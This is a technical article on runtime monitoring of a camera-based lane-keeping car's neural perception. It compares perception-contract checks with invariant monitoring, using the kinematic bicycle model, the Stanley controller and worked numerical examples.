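# Runtime monitoring of neural perception with perception contracts, compared with monitoring the system's invariant

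## Background: a camera-steered vehicle, its invariant and its latent variables

Runtime monitoring of neural perception means checking, while a vehicle or robot is operating, whether its neural network's output is good enough to act on. A common case is a car that keeps its lane by camera. A network estimates the car's position in the lane from each image, and a steering program acts on the estimate. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) argues that staying in the lane on a dry road at low speed shows rather little about the car's perception at higher speed or on a wet road, because an estimate that does no harm at one speed can break the car's safety condition at another. The paper proposes checking each estimate against a perception contract, a formula that specifies which estimation errors the system can tolerate. An estimate that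 passes is also tolerable at the other speeds and road conditions in the paper's mathematical model of the car.

### The closed loop

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides a camera-steered vehicle into a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the physical dynamics, which together form a loop. The environment's state includes the car's position, direction and speed, the road surface and the light. The camera converts that state into an image.

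The next steps in processing the image depend on the system. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) describes them for a lane-keeping car that the 2023 paper also uses. Software crops the image, corrects the lens distortion and scales the result to 512 by 256 pixels. LaneNet, a neural network for lane detection, finds the pixels that belong to lane markings and groups them by marking. Another routine fits a curve to each marking and projects the curves onto a view from above. The resulting estimate consists of two numbers, the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle between its heading and the lane. The controller, which has no learned components, computes a steering command from this estimate. The car moves under that command for a fraction of a second, and the loop repeats from the new state.

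Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, compress the loop into one equation. With s for the state, it is

s(t+1) = f( s(t), g( h( s(t), e ) ) )

where e stands for environmental conditions such as lighting, fog and rain, h for camera and network taken together, g for the controller and f for the physics. The true state enters twice. It goes into h, which may get it wrong, and it goes into f, which moves the real car from its real position whatever h has delivered. Without h, as Miao and colleagues note, this would be a classical control system, and engineers could apply a large stock of established methods for proving it safe.

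### Ground truth, latent variables and invariants

The ground truth is the true value of the quantities that perception estimates, which here are the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. A latent variable is anything else in the environment that affects behaviour, such as speed or the wetness of the road. (Machine-learning papers also use "latent" in a different sense, for a network's internal representation of an image.) Latent variables can affect the car's motion, the image, or both. Hsieh and colleagues, for instance, list pavement moisture among the factors that influence the network's output.

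Engineers can't prove theorems about a real road, so they write an environment model, a simplified mathematical description of the vehicle and its surroundings. The model must have a counterpart for every move the real environment can make, and it may also allow moves that never happen. For example, Astorga and colleagues describe a model that lets the vehicle skid by up to some amount without representing how wet the road is. If the system is safe against everything the model allows, it is safe in any real environment that the model covers in this way.

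A safety property is a condition that must hold at all times, for example that the car is inside its lane. In the 2023 paper, the property refers only to the ground truth and the controller's own state, not to latent variables, so the same property applies to the model and to the real road. The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an inductive invariant, which is a condition that holds in every initial state and that every step preserves. By induction, the invariant holds at every step, so if it also implies the safety property, the system is safe. The safety property itself is often not inductive, because a car can be just inside its lane and already unable to avoid leaving it.

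The description so far covers the car and its controller. The network has no comparable starting point, because no formal specification defines which images correspond to which ground truth. A car 40 cm from the centre of its lane could produce a huge variety of images, depending on shadows, worn paint, other traffic and the camera itself, and the set of these images has no known mathematical description. Hsieh and colleagues point out that the requirement to stay in a lane is fairly obvious, but the lane itself is hard to define by thresholds on pixel intensity. They model the camera as a function of state and environmental conditions, but conclude that it makes no sense to try to prove anything about that function, because how it depends on those conditions is unknown. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still calls writing formal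 specifications over learned representations an open challenge.

One can verify narrower properties of a network, such as local robustness, which requires that a slightly altered image give nearly the same output. This is useful against adversarial inputs, but a robust network can still give the same bad estimate for an image and all similar images. A perception contract is appealing because it relates the estimate directly to the ground truth, without referring to pixels.

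### The lane-tracking example

The main example in the 2023 paper is a Polaris GEM E2, a small electric vehicle, run in a simulator with its actual controller code. The lane is straight, and its centre line lies along the x-axis. The car's position (x, y) is the midpoint of its front axle, and its heading θ is measured anticlockwise from the lane's direction. Perception estimates the cross-track error d = −y and the heading error ψ = −θ, so d is positive when the car is to the right of the centre line, and ψ is positive when the car points to the right of the lane's direction. A positive steering angle δ turns the car to the left.

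| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W | lane width | 4.0 m |
| ΔT | duration of one step | 0.05 s |
| v | forward speed | 2.5 to 3.0 m/s |
| L | wheelbase (distance between the axles) | 1.75 m |
| K | controller gain | 0.45 |
| δmax | steering limit | 0.61 rad, about 35° |

The motion follows the kinematic bicycle model, a textbook simplification that merges each pair of wheels into one. With a prime for the value one step later, the equations are:

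x′ = x + v · cos(θ + δ) · ΔT

y′ = y + v · sin(θ + δ) · ΔT

θ′ = θ + (v / L) · sin δ · ΔT

The position along the road, x, plays no part in staying in the lane. Written in terms of the two errors, what remains is

d′ = d − v · ΔT · sin(δ − ψ)

ψ′ = ψ − (v · ΔT / L) · sin δ

The steering command comes from the Stanley controller, a well-studied rule for following a path:

δ = ψ + arctan(0.45 · d / v)

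with the result cut off at plus or minus 0.61 radians. The term ψ turns the front wheel parallel to the lane. The arctangent turns it further, towards the centre line, by an angle that increases with the distance from the line and decreases with speed. The errors in this rule are the estimated ones, because the controller has nothing else to work with. The errors in the equations of motion are the true ones. With perfect perception the two coincide.

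For example, a car moving at 2.8 m/s might be 1 m to the right of the centre line and point 0.1 radians (about 6°) further to the right. With a correct estimate, the rule gives δ = 0.1 + arctan(0.161) ≈ 0.259 radians to the left. One step later, the car has travelled 14 cm, d has fallen from 1 m to about 0.978 m, and ψ has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.079 radians.

The car is safe as long as |d| ≤ 2 m, half the width of the lane. This condition is not inductive. Put the car 1.99 m to the right of the line, pointing 0.8 radians (46°) outwards. It is still in the lane, and perception may be flawless, but the steering limit of 0.61 radians leaves the front wheel pointing outwards, and at 2.8 m/s the next step takes d to about 2.02 m. So the proof needs a stronger condition. Astorga and colleagues use the function

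V(d, ψ) = √(d² + ψ²)

which measures how far the car is from the desired state, centred and aligned with the lane. It adds metres to radians, so an offset of 1 m counts as much as a heading error of 57°. The invariant is that V must not grow from one step to the next: V(d′, ψ′) ≤ V(d, ψ). Because this compares two moments, a formal treatment stores the previous values as part of the state. In the step worked out above, V falls from 1.005 to 0.981.

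The paper allows initial states with |d| at most 1.2 m and |ψ| at most 15°, for which V is at most about 1.23. If V never grows, the car stays safe, because |d| can never exceed about 1.23 m and the lane boundary is at 2 m.

The strict invariant is too demanding for any real perception system. If the car is 2 cm to the right of the line and perfectly aligned with it, but the estimate places it 3 cm to the left, the controller steers very slightly right and V grows by the equivalent of less than a millimetre. This is harmless but violates the invariant. Astorga and colleagues also use a relaxed version, V(d′, ψ′) ≤ max(V(d, ψ), ρ), which lets V rise as long as it does not exceed a threshold ρ. The bound of 1.23 m still holds with ρ = 1.0, the value used in their relaxed experiments.

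The paper formally lists x, y and θ as this model's latent variables, but d and ψ fix y and θ, and x makes no difference on a straight road. Speed appears in the table of constants, with a range instead of a single value, and the paper treats it as a latent variable in its argument about monitoring. Once the ground truth is given, speed is the only free quantity that has any effect. It enters both the controller's rule and the motion, since the car covers 12.5 cm per step at 2.5 m/s and 15 cm at 3.0 m/s. The model has no term for wetness or tyre slip, so it does not distinguish a wet road from a dry one.

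### Two monitors, and where they belong

A runtime monitor observes a running system and raises an alarm when some condition fails. An invariant monitor checks that the system currently satisfies its invariant, in this example that the true V has stayed within its bound. Astorga and colleagues call this naive monitoring. A contract monitor checks that the current pair of ground truth and estimate satisfies the perception contract.

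Most research on monitoring perception has taken other approaches. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, a survey by Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), groups monitors by whether they inspect the network's input, internal activations or output. Some input monitors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. A large rebuilding error suggests an image unlike those in its training data. One method for monitoring internal activations records the range of values that each neuron took during training and flags any image that drives a neuron outside its range. Output monitors check how confident or how stable the prediction is. The survey finds weaknesses in every group. Input monitors catch obvious anomalies but have difficulty with subtler ones such as rare environmental conditions, internal monitors often need a lot of computing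 power, and output monitors are less reliable because networks tend to be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations.

These methods look for signs that an estimate may be bad, and none of them needs the ground truth. The contract monitor also examines the network's output, but it compares that output with the true value, which another instrument has to supply. It is most similar to a further group of monitors described in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), which use a second sensor, such as a lidar, to check the network's interpretation of the camera image. The invariant monitor does not inspect the network. It resembles the traditional safety monitors of control engineering, which apply simple rules to measured quantities such as speed and distance. The same paper notes that such monitors often assume that perception is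 reliable.

The methods also differ in what they count as a failure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check whether the system is within its operational design domain (the conditions for which its designers intended it), monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data, and monitors that detect inputs on which this particular model fails. It separates the last two because a network can do well on unfamiliar images and badly on familiar ones. The contract monitor is of the third kind. A network that outputs a number, such as an estimate of d, always makes some error, so, as Ferreira and colleagues observe, one must choose a threshold above which an error counts as a failure. A perception contract derives this threshold from the control loop. An error is acceptable if the car,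 acting on the estimate, still preserves its invariant, so the tolerable error can be large in the middle of the lane and small near its edge. Ferreira and colleagues recommend using the application to refine what a monitor checks, and describe the idea as unexplored in the monitoring of machine learning, although the 2023 paper on perception contracts had already done much the same.

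## The perception contract and its safety theorem

Astorga and colleagues define a tolerable error exactly, using a model in which the controller and the environment take turns. On its turn, the controller reads an estimate and issues a new command while the car stands still. The car then moves under that command during the environment's turn.

A configuration is the complete state of the modelled system at one moment: whose turn it is, the ground truth p, the latest command u, the model's latent variables m and the controller's internal memory c. The invariant, Inv, is a condition on configurations. Suppose it is the controller's turn and the configuration (p, u, m, c) satisfies Inv. An estimate p̂ preserves the invariant at this configuration if, for every command u′ and new memory c′ that the controller can produce from p̂ and c, the configuration (p, u′, m, c′) with the environment to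 move also satisfies Inv. The ground truth is still p in the new configuration because an error in estimating the car's position does not change its actual position.

The definition is only useful if the invariant restricts the command. If Inv required only that the car be in its lane, every estimate would preserve it, because the car does not move in the controller's turn. A bad estimate could then produce a command that takes the car out of its lane in the next turn. Hsieh's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, gives an example in which a vehicle commutes along a line between home and work and must stay inside a fence. The vehicle is still inside the fence after the controller's turn, even if the controller has just set a target beyond it. Hsieh therefore requires the target to be either home or work between the two turns. The proof then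 shows separately that the controller establishes this condition and that the vehicle's motion stays inside the fence whenever the condition holds. In the lane-tracking example, the rule about V already restricts the command, because the current state and the steering angle determine the next values of d and ψ.

### The contract and the largest admissible set

A perception contract is a formula PC(p, p̂) about a ground truth and an estimate. Whenever it holds, p̂ must preserve the invariant at every configuration that satisfies the invariant and has ground truth p. In symbols, for all values of the variables,

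PC(p, p̂) and Inv(controller's turn, p, u, m, c) and Ctrl(c, p̂, c′, u′) imply Inv(environment's turn, p, u′, m, c′)

where Ctrl(c, p̂, c′, u′) means that the controller, with memory c and estimate p̂, can respond with command u′ and memory c′.

Once p and p̂ are fixed, "every" covers all values of the latent variables m, the controller's memory c and the previous command u. It does not cover other ground truths or anything outside the model. In the lane-tracking example, the controller has no memory and overwrites the previous command, so only speed can still vary.

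For example, suppose a car is 1.2 m to the right of the centre line and aligned with the lane. The network estimates the distance correctly but estimates that the car points 0.2 radians (about 11°) to the left. At 2.5 m/s, the controller computes −0.2 + arctan(0.216) ≈ 0.013 radians and steers very slightly left, so V falls. At 3.0 m/s, the arctangent is smaller and the command is about −0.022 radians, so the car steers right, away from the line, and V rises. Because the estimate preserves the invariant at 2.5 m/s but not at 3.0 m/s, a contract for the whole speed range must exclude this pair of true state and estimate. A contract for a model with speed fixed at 2.5 m/s could include it.

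Astorga and colleagues write Γ for the set of all pairs (p, p̂) such that p̂ preserves the invariant at every configuration that satisfies the invariant and has ground truth p. Every contract describes a subset of Γ. The formula that is always false is also a contract, but no network could satisfy it, so a useful contract has to cover much of Γ. Γ itself would be the least restrictive contract, but a manageable logic may have no formula for it, because its definition quantifies over infinitely many configurations and depends on the sines and arctangents of the control loop.

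The car at 1.2 m gives an idea of the difficulty. An estimate (d̂, ψ̂) belongs to Γ for this ground truth exactly when the controller steers left or straight ahead at every speed in the range:

ψ̂ + arctan(0.45 · d̂ / v) ≥ 0 for all v from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s

The most demanding speed is 3.0 m/s when d̂ is positive and 2.5 m/s when it is negative. The boundary therefore consists of two different curves that meet at a kink, and it changes with the true position and heading. The conditions 0 ≤ d̂ ≤ 3 and ψ̂ ≥ −0.14 · d̂ describe a wedge with straight sides inside this set, which is far easier for a solver to reason about. The wedge leaves out some harmless estimates, such as one that places the car 10 cm to the left of the line, pointing 0.1 radians to the right. Given that estimate, the controller would still correctly steer left.

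The contracts in the 2023 paper are of this simpler kind, Boolean combinations of linear inequalities. Joining two contracts with "or" gives another contract, since the definition applies to each pair separately, so one can always enlarge a contract, though the formula gets longer. *2 Research Directions and 2 Ideas* (2022), a set of notes that precedes the paper, considers searching for the largest region that a given formal language can express. It lists as drawbacks that the region may still be too complex and that two candidates may not be comparable because neither contains the other. The notes also list the more modest aim of finding simple expressions that cover all the observed pairs, which is close to how Astorga and colleagues later learned contracts from examples.

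### How much error the invariant tolerates

The simplest contract gives the network one error bound for all positions, say 20 cm. Mitra and colleagues report that such uniform bounds work in fairly stationary environments but become too restrictive as conditions vary more. A general contract can let the bound depend on the position. How the bound then varies depends on how one writes the invariant. Astorga and colleagues expect it to be looser in mid-lane than near the edge, but the strict rule that V must never grow has almost the opposite effect.

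The equations of motion show why. For an aligned car at distance d to the right of the line, moving at 2.8 m/s, V does not grow exactly when 0 ≤ sin δ ≤ 10.8 · d. When d is about 5 cm or more, the steering cannot reach the upper limit, so the car only has to steer left or go straight. If the network estimates the heading correctly, it only has to place the car on the correct side of the line. Its estimate of the car's position can be 1.2 m too far left when the car is 1.2 m from the line, but only 2 cm too far left when the car is 2 cm away. When the car is exactly on the line, the steering command must be exactly zero, which no real network can guarantee.

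Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, ran into this problem with the same vehicle and network. Their method could certify hardly any of the network's estimates around the centre of the lane. They relate this to a known result in control theory, that feedback of limited resolution cannot drive a system all the way to its target state. They add that the failure matters little, since a car in the middle of its lane is safe. They fixed the problem by using a different invariant, V ≤ 1.27, with the constant derived by hand. This removed the failures near the centre. Failures remained where the car was far from the line and pointing away from it, which is correct because those states are unsafe. *2 Research Directions and 2 Ideas* attributes the problem to using a proof that assumes perfect perception, and suggests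 searching for the function V and the contract together.

Astorga and colleagues instead keep the original V and use the relaxed rule, which lets V rise up to ρ. With ρ = 1.0, this rule is tighter than the 2022 barrier, which lets the car drift from 1.0 to 1.27.

The relaxed rule restores the expected pattern. In one step at up to 3.0 m/s, the car moves at most 15 cm and turns by at most 0.05 radians, so V can grow by at most about 0.16. With ρ = 1.0, any estimate therefore preserves the invariant as long as V is at most 0.84. At 1.2 m from the line, V exceeds ρ, so the strict rule applies and the network again has to get the direction of steering right. A monitor that checked membership in Γ would therefore raise no alarm about an estimate that is metres off while the car is near the middle, and could raise one only after the car had drifted outwards. Engineers who want earlier alarms can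 choose a smaller ρ, but the monitor would then reject more harmless errors. With ρ = 0.3, for instance, the zone in which every estimate passes would shrink to V ≤ 0.14.

### From the model to the real road

All of this concerns the environment model. To say anything about a real road, one has to connect the two, and Astorga and colleagues do so first for a car with perfect perception. The connection is a simulation relation, which pairs states of the real environment with states of the model under three conditions:

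- Paired states have the same ground truth.
- Every initial state of the real environment has an initial state of the model as a partner.
- Whenever the real environment moves under some command, the model can move from the partner state under the same command and arrive at a partner of the new real state.

The simple model and the realistic one can have entirely different latent variables. In Hsieh's commuting example, the simple model has no velocity. It lets the vehicle cover any share of the distance to its target, from nothing up to the full distance plus a fixed overshoot. A more realistic version sets the velocity in proportion to the remaining distance, so the share covered in one step is the controller gain times the elapsed time. Hsieh limits the gain so that this product never exceeds the largest share the simple model allows, which makes every move of the realistic vehicle also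 a move in the simple model.

Theorem 2.1 of the 2023 paper states that if the model simulates the real environment, and an invariant proves the controller safe in the model under perfect perception, then the controller is safe in the real environment under perfect perception. The proof uses induction on the number of steps to show that for every configuration the real system can reach, the model can reach one with the same ground truth, command and controller memory, and with paired environment states. The condition on initial states ensures this at the start. A controller's turn depends only on the ground truth and the memory, which match, so the controller can do the same in the model. In an environment's turn, the simulation relation guarantees that the model has a matching move. Since the safety property refers only to ground truth and controller memory, a violation in the real environment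 would also appear in the model, where the invariant rules it out.

### The theorem for neural perception

With a network in the loop, the controller receives p̂ instead of p, and the real car can reach states that it would never reach with perfect perception. Theorem 3.1 covers this case. It has four premises:

1. The environment model simulates the real environment.
2. Inv is an inductive invariant of the controller and the model under perfect perception, and it implies safety.
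3. PC is a perception contract for Inv.
4. In every configuration that the real system can reach, the network's estimate satisfies PC(p, p̂).

The conclusion is that the real car, steered by the network's estimates, is safe.

The induction now shows that every reachable state of the real system has a partner in the model that satisfies Inv. The initial states have such partners. In a controller's turn, the network outputs an estimate p̂, and by premise 4 the pair (p, p̂) satisfies the contract. The partner has the same ground truth p and satisfies Inv, so the contract guarantees that Inv still holds after the controller acts on p̂. In an environment's turn, the simulation relation gives a matching move of the model, and Inv still holds after this move because it is inductive. It would not be enough for Inv to hold merely in all states reachable with perfect perception, because the car may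 no longer be in one of those states.

The step for the controller's turn is also why the contract has to cover every configuration with ground truth p. The induction provides some partner state in the model, but the contract contains no information about that state's latent variables, such as speed. If the formula guaranteed the invariant at only one speed, the proof would not cover partner states with other speeds.

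### What one can prove and what one can only test

Premises 2 and 3 concern the controller's program, the model's equations and the formula PC, which are all mathematical objects that automatic tools can reason about. To check the contract condition, Astorga and colleagues used Gurobi, an optimisation solver that approximates trigonometric functions. It sometimes returned false counterexamples, which were pairs that the contract already excluded. When it returned only false counterexamples, they accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that they had technically not proved it in those cases.

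Premise 1 is about the real world, and comparing the model with a car or a detailed simulator checks it only for the runs one has tried. Hsieh used recorded simulations to estimate the positions that a small racing car and a quadrotor could reach on the way to a target. The car's estimated range stayed inside the fence, but the quadrotor could overshoot and temporarily leave the fenced area, so Hsieh found no safe abstraction for it. Taken literally, the lane-tracking model fails premise 1 for any real car. At a given speed, its equations allow exactly one next state for each command, so a car that ends up a millimetre elsewhere because of tyre slip makes a move that the model doesn't allow. To cover real driving, the model would need a margin of error in its motion.

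Premise 4 depends on images, and nobody has a formal description of the images that belong to a given ground truth. Tools for verifying neural networks relate a network's output to its input image, whereas the contract relates the output to the ground truth behind that image. Mitra and colleagues therefore conclude that these tools cannot prove that a network satisfies its perception contract, although Astorga and colleagues mention that they could check a network against its contract. The remaining option is to run the network on many images with known ground truth.

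Premise 4 concerns the states the real system can reach, so the network should be tested on those states, but they depend on the network's errors, which the tests are meant to assess. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that this looks circular in *Refining Perception Contracts*, a study of automated aircraft landing and drone racing. They answer that a very crude overestimate of the reachable states is enough to start with, and the contract can then prove a much stronger requirement. For an inductive invariant, it is enough that the network satisfies the contract wherever the invariant allows the car to be, since the induction never leads outside that region. In the lane-tracking example, a bound of 1.23 on V permits heading errors of up to 70° when the car is near the centre line, while the training images of Astorga and colleagues cover headings only up to 15°. Success on such images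 would therefore not settle premise 4 on its own.

### Origins and the set-valued form

The idea of deriving tolerable errors from the control loop is older than the name "perception contract". Hsieh and colleagues proposed it in their 2021 preprint and developed it in the 2022 paper under the name "approximate abstraction of perception". They use a function M rather than a formula. M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of possible estimates. They divide the states into cells, and in each cell, linear regression on the network's outputs gives a typical estimate for each ground truth, including any systematic bias. A solver then finds the smallest distance, over all states in the cell, between the typical estimate and an estimate that would break the invariant. M(x) is a ball around the typical estimate with a radius just short of that distance. Every estimate in the ball therefore preserves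 the invariant, but the network's actual outputs may fall outside it, so the abstraction is only approximate.

The 2023 paper replaced balls with formulas, which can describe regions of any shape, and added latent variables and controllers with memory. Astorga and colleagues also asked for contracts that include every safe pair in the training data. They state that the older abstractions are not perception contracts in their sense, but their formal definition requires only that each allowed pair preserve the invariant. The balls meet that requirement for the model used in 2022, though they do not cover all the observed safe pairs.

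Later papers returned to sets and kept the new name. In the version of Miao and colleagues, with f for the physics, g for the controller and h for camera and network together, M is a perception contract relative to an invariant set R and a set E′ of environmental conditions if it satisfies two conditions:

- Conformance: h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state x in R and every condition e in E′.
- Correctness: f(x, g(z)) lies in R for every state x in R and every estimate z in M(x).

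Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier to satisfy but correctness harder to satisfy. Li and colleagues use the same two conditions but define correctness over whole runs. No run may violate the requirement, whichever estimates from M(x) the system receives in place of the network's. This definition suits a landing aircraft, whose permitted region shrinks as it approaches the runway. They note that real networks are unlikely to conform perfectly, and their landing contract contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates.

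A formula PC can be rewritten as a set by letting M(p) contain all p̂ for which PC(p, p̂) holds, but the two definitions still differ in two ways. First, the set-valued definition makes conformance part of being a contract, so calling M a contract for a certain network is partly an empirical claim. Astorga and colleagues keep that claim separate, as premise 4 of their theorem. Second, M takes the whole state x, which may include speed, and this affects monitoring. M could allow the heading error of 0.2 radians from the earlier example at 2.5 m/s and forbid it at 3.0 m/s, so passing the check at the lower speed would not show that the car passes at the higher one. A check covers other speeds only if the contract depends on the ground truth alone.

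## What a passed contract check guarantees beyond the current state

Both monitors need a measurement of the car's true position and heading, which, as Miao and colleagues object, an ordinary vehicle does not have. Suppose that it is available. Let p₀ be the ground truth at one moment and p̂₀ the network's estimate, and let u₀, m₀ and c₀ be the actual command, latent variables and controller memory. The invariant monitor evaluates

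Inv(controller's turn, p₀, u₀, m₀, c₀)

which is a statement about a single configuration. The contract monitor evaluates PC(p₀, p̂₀). By the definition of a contract, a pass means that p̂₀ preserves the invariant at every modelled configuration that has ground truth p₀ and satisfies the invariant. The actual speed does not enter, so the result holds for a car in the same position, with the same estimate, at any speed in the model. It also holds whatever the controller has stored from earlier and perhaps worse estimates. In practice this means that the contract monitor needs no measurement of the latent variables, which is useful for something like the grip of the road.

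Because this guarantee covers only configurations that satisfy the invariant, a pass does not show that the car is in one of them. For example, Hsieh and colleagues used the condition V ≤ 1.27 for the same vehicle. If the car is already 1.9 m from the centre line, no configuration with that ground truth satisfies the invariant. Every estimate then belongs to Γ, however inaccurate, because there is no configuration at which it could fail. A monitor that tested only membership in Γ would therefore raise no alarm when the car was about to leave its lane. Astorga and colleagues present the contract check as a better choice than the invariant check, but this example shows why a monitor needs both.

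### One estimate at three speeds

Suppose the lane-tracking car is 1.2 m to the right of the centre line and is heading 0.1 radians to the right. Then V = √(1.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.204, which is above the threshold ρ = 1.0, so V must not rise under either the strict or the relaxed invariant. The network underestimates both errors and outputs a distance of 0.6 m and a heading error of zero. The table gives the next state for this estimate and for a better one of 0.9 m and 0.05 radians.

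| Estimate | Speed (m/s) | Steering δ | Next d | Next ψ | Next V² | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | 2.5 | 0.1076 | 1.1991 | 0.0923 | 1.4463 | holds |
| (0.6, 0) | 2.8 | 0.0961 | 1.2005 | 0.0923 | 1.4498 | holds |
| (0.6, 0) | 3.0 | 0.0898 | 1.2015 | 0.0923 | 1.4522 | fails |
| (0.9, 0.05) | 2.5 | 0.2106 | 1.1862 | 0.0851 | 1.4143 | holds |
| (0.9, 0.05) | 2.8 | 0.1936 | 1.1869 | 0.0846 | 1.4159 | holds |
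| (0.9, 0.05) | 3.0 | 0.1842 | 1.1874 | 0.0843 | 1.4170 | holds |

To move towards the line, the car has to steer left by more than the 0.1 radians by which it points right. With the estimate (0.6, 0), the controller computes a steering angle of arctan(0.27 / v), which exceeds 0.1 radians only below about 2.69 m/s. Between that speed and about 2.81 m/s, the car moves away from the line, but its heading improves enough that V still falls. Above about 2.81 m/s, the improvement in heading is too small and V rises. With the estimate (0.9, 0.05), the steering angle exceeds 0.1 radians at every speed in the range, so both errors shrink.

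So an invariant monitor on a car at 2.5 m/s would not raise an alarm about an estimate that halves the distance to the line, but a contract for the whole speed range has to exclude that estimate. In four of their six lane-tracking experiments, Astorga and colleagues fixed the speed at 2.8 m/s, where (0.6, 0) just passes. A pass under one of those contracts would guarantee nothing at 3.0 m/s. They therefore label their training examples separately for the fixed speed and for the range.

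### The road with three lanes

Astorga and colleagues illustrate the same effect with an image from their simulator. The car is in the rightmost of three lanes, close to the middle lane and heading towards it. LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the estimate places the car in the left lane of a two-lane road, and the controller keeps the car on its current heading when it should steer right. According to the paper, keeping this heading preserves the invariant at a lower speed but violates it at a higher one. An invariant monitor on a slow car could therefore miss a perception failure that the contract rejects.

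The paper doesn't give the two speeds or the estimate, and its explanation leaves out a step. If the car is heading away from its lane centre and the controller steers exactly straight, the distance grows while the heading error stays the same. V then rises and the strict invariant fails, whatever the speed. Speed can affect the result only if the car still steers slightly to the right, as in a mirror image of the example above, or if the result depends on the threshold ρ.

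The threshold alone can produce the effect. If the car is 0.97 m to the left of its lane centre and pointing 0.14 radians further left, but the network estimates that it is centred and aligned, the steering command is zero at any speed. At 2.5 m/s, V rises from 0.980 to 0.997, which the relaxed invariant allows. At 3.0 m/s, it rises to 1.001, which violates the relaxed invariant. Here the estimate is equally wrong at both speeds, and the car fails at 3.0 m/s only because it travels 2.5 cm further per step.

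Research on other perception tasks also finds that the harm of an error depends on the situation. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated driving, notes that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close and harmless when it is far away. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which relates perception errors to accident rates, also considers speed. Driving faster does not make a sensor more likely to miss an object 80 m away, but the car needs a longer safety distance, so a miss at 80 m may start to matter. In the simulations of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), a given probability of perception failure reduced the safety of fast driving more on the open road than at intersections, but reduced the safety of slow driving more at intersections. These papers deal with rates of missed objects, while a perception contract applies the idea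 to a single estimate, for which one can compute exactly, within the model, whether the error matters.

### Four checks in order of strength

The paper compares two monitors in a way that obscures a third, intermediate one. It first describes naive monitoring as checking whether the system is within its invariant. Its later example is about whether perception *keeps* the car within the invariant, which is a question about the next state and depends on the estimate. Treating these as separate checks, and distinguishing Γ from a learned formula, gives four checks. The last column applies them to the estimate (0.6, 0) at 2.5 m/s.

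| Check | Condition | Needed at runtime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant monitor | The current state satisfies the invariant | Ground truth, and anything else in the invariant | pass |
| One-step check | Acting on the estimate preserves the invariant at the current latent values | Ground truth, estimate, latent variables, controller memory | pass |
| Membership in Γ | Acting on the estimate preserves the invariant at all modelled latent values | Ground truth, estimate | fail |
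| Learned contract | The pair satisfies the formula PC | Ground truth, estimate | fail |

Any pair that satisfies a valid learned contract belongs to Γ. If the car is also inside its invariant, with latent values that the model includes, the one-step check succeeds too. The condition on the current state is a separate premise, for the reason given earlier. In the experiments at a fixed 2.8 m/s, the model has a single speed and the controller has no memory, so membership in Γ reduces to the one-step check and has no advantage over monitoring the car's own next move.

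These implications do not hold in reverse. The pair (0.6, 0) passes the one-step check at 2.5 m/s but is not in Γ, and a pair in Γ can fail a learned contract. For example, one contract printed in the 2023 paper applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the line and points 0.10 to 0.16 radians to the right, towards the line. If the car is 1.0 m to the left and points 0.12 radians to the right, a correct estimate would make the controller steer slightly right. If the network gets the distance right but estimates the heading error as 0.26 radians, the controller instead steers left, away from the line, by 0.08 radians at 2.5 m/s and 0.11 at 3.0 m/s. This is still less than the 0.12 radians by which the car points towards the line, so the car approaches the line and its heading error shrinks at every speed in the range. The estimate is therefore harmless, but it fails the printed contract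 because it is 0.14 radians too high and the contract allows at most 0.132 in this case.

If the car moves as the model predicts, an invariant monitor that runs at every step gives the same result as the one-step check, 0.05 seconds later. Despite this delay, the invariant monitor has the advantage of measuring what the car actually did. Suppose the network outputs (0.9, 0.05) at 2.5 m/s, the contract monitor passes the pair, and the car then skids 5 cm outwards on ice. V rises from 1.204 to about 1.239. The invariant monitor would detect this at the next step, but the contract monitor would not, because it compares estimates with positions and never checks the motion. If the network estimates the new position well, the next pair passes too.

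So the contract check is stronger than the invariant check because it also covers speeds other than the car's current one, but weaker because its result for the current speed depends on the model. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) express the general rule in one formula: a guarantee proved for a model carries over to the real system only if the assumptions connecting the two hold.

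### How far "all states" reaches

A passed check guarantees that the current perception will maintain the invariant in all states with the current ground truth. In their section on experiments, Astorga and colleagues write that the guarantee holds "in all states of the system satisfying the invariant", which is false if read literally. For example, the estimate (0.9, 0.05) passes for a car 1.2 m to the right of the line. If a car 1.2 m to the left, pointing 0.1 radians further left, receives the same estimate, the controller steers that car left as well. At 2.5 m/s, V then rises in a single step from 1.204 to 1.244. The formula they give to their solver supports the narrower reading, since it uses the same ground truth before and after the controller acts. They probably intended this reading, because their example varies only speed and road wetness.

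If a car drives down a test road at 2.5 m/s and every pair passes, then none of the recorded estimates would have been harmful at 3.0 m/s in the position where it was made. This doesn't prove that a whole run at 3.0 m/s would be safe, because the faster car would visit different positions. After one step from the starting point in the table, with the estimate (0.9, 0.05), the slower car is 1.1862 m from the line and the faster one 1.1874 m. The gap is only about a millimetre, but it can grow much larger over many steps, and the two cars also take their pictures from different points along the road. To show that the fast run is safe, one also needs evidence that the network satisfies the contract at the positions the fast car would visit.

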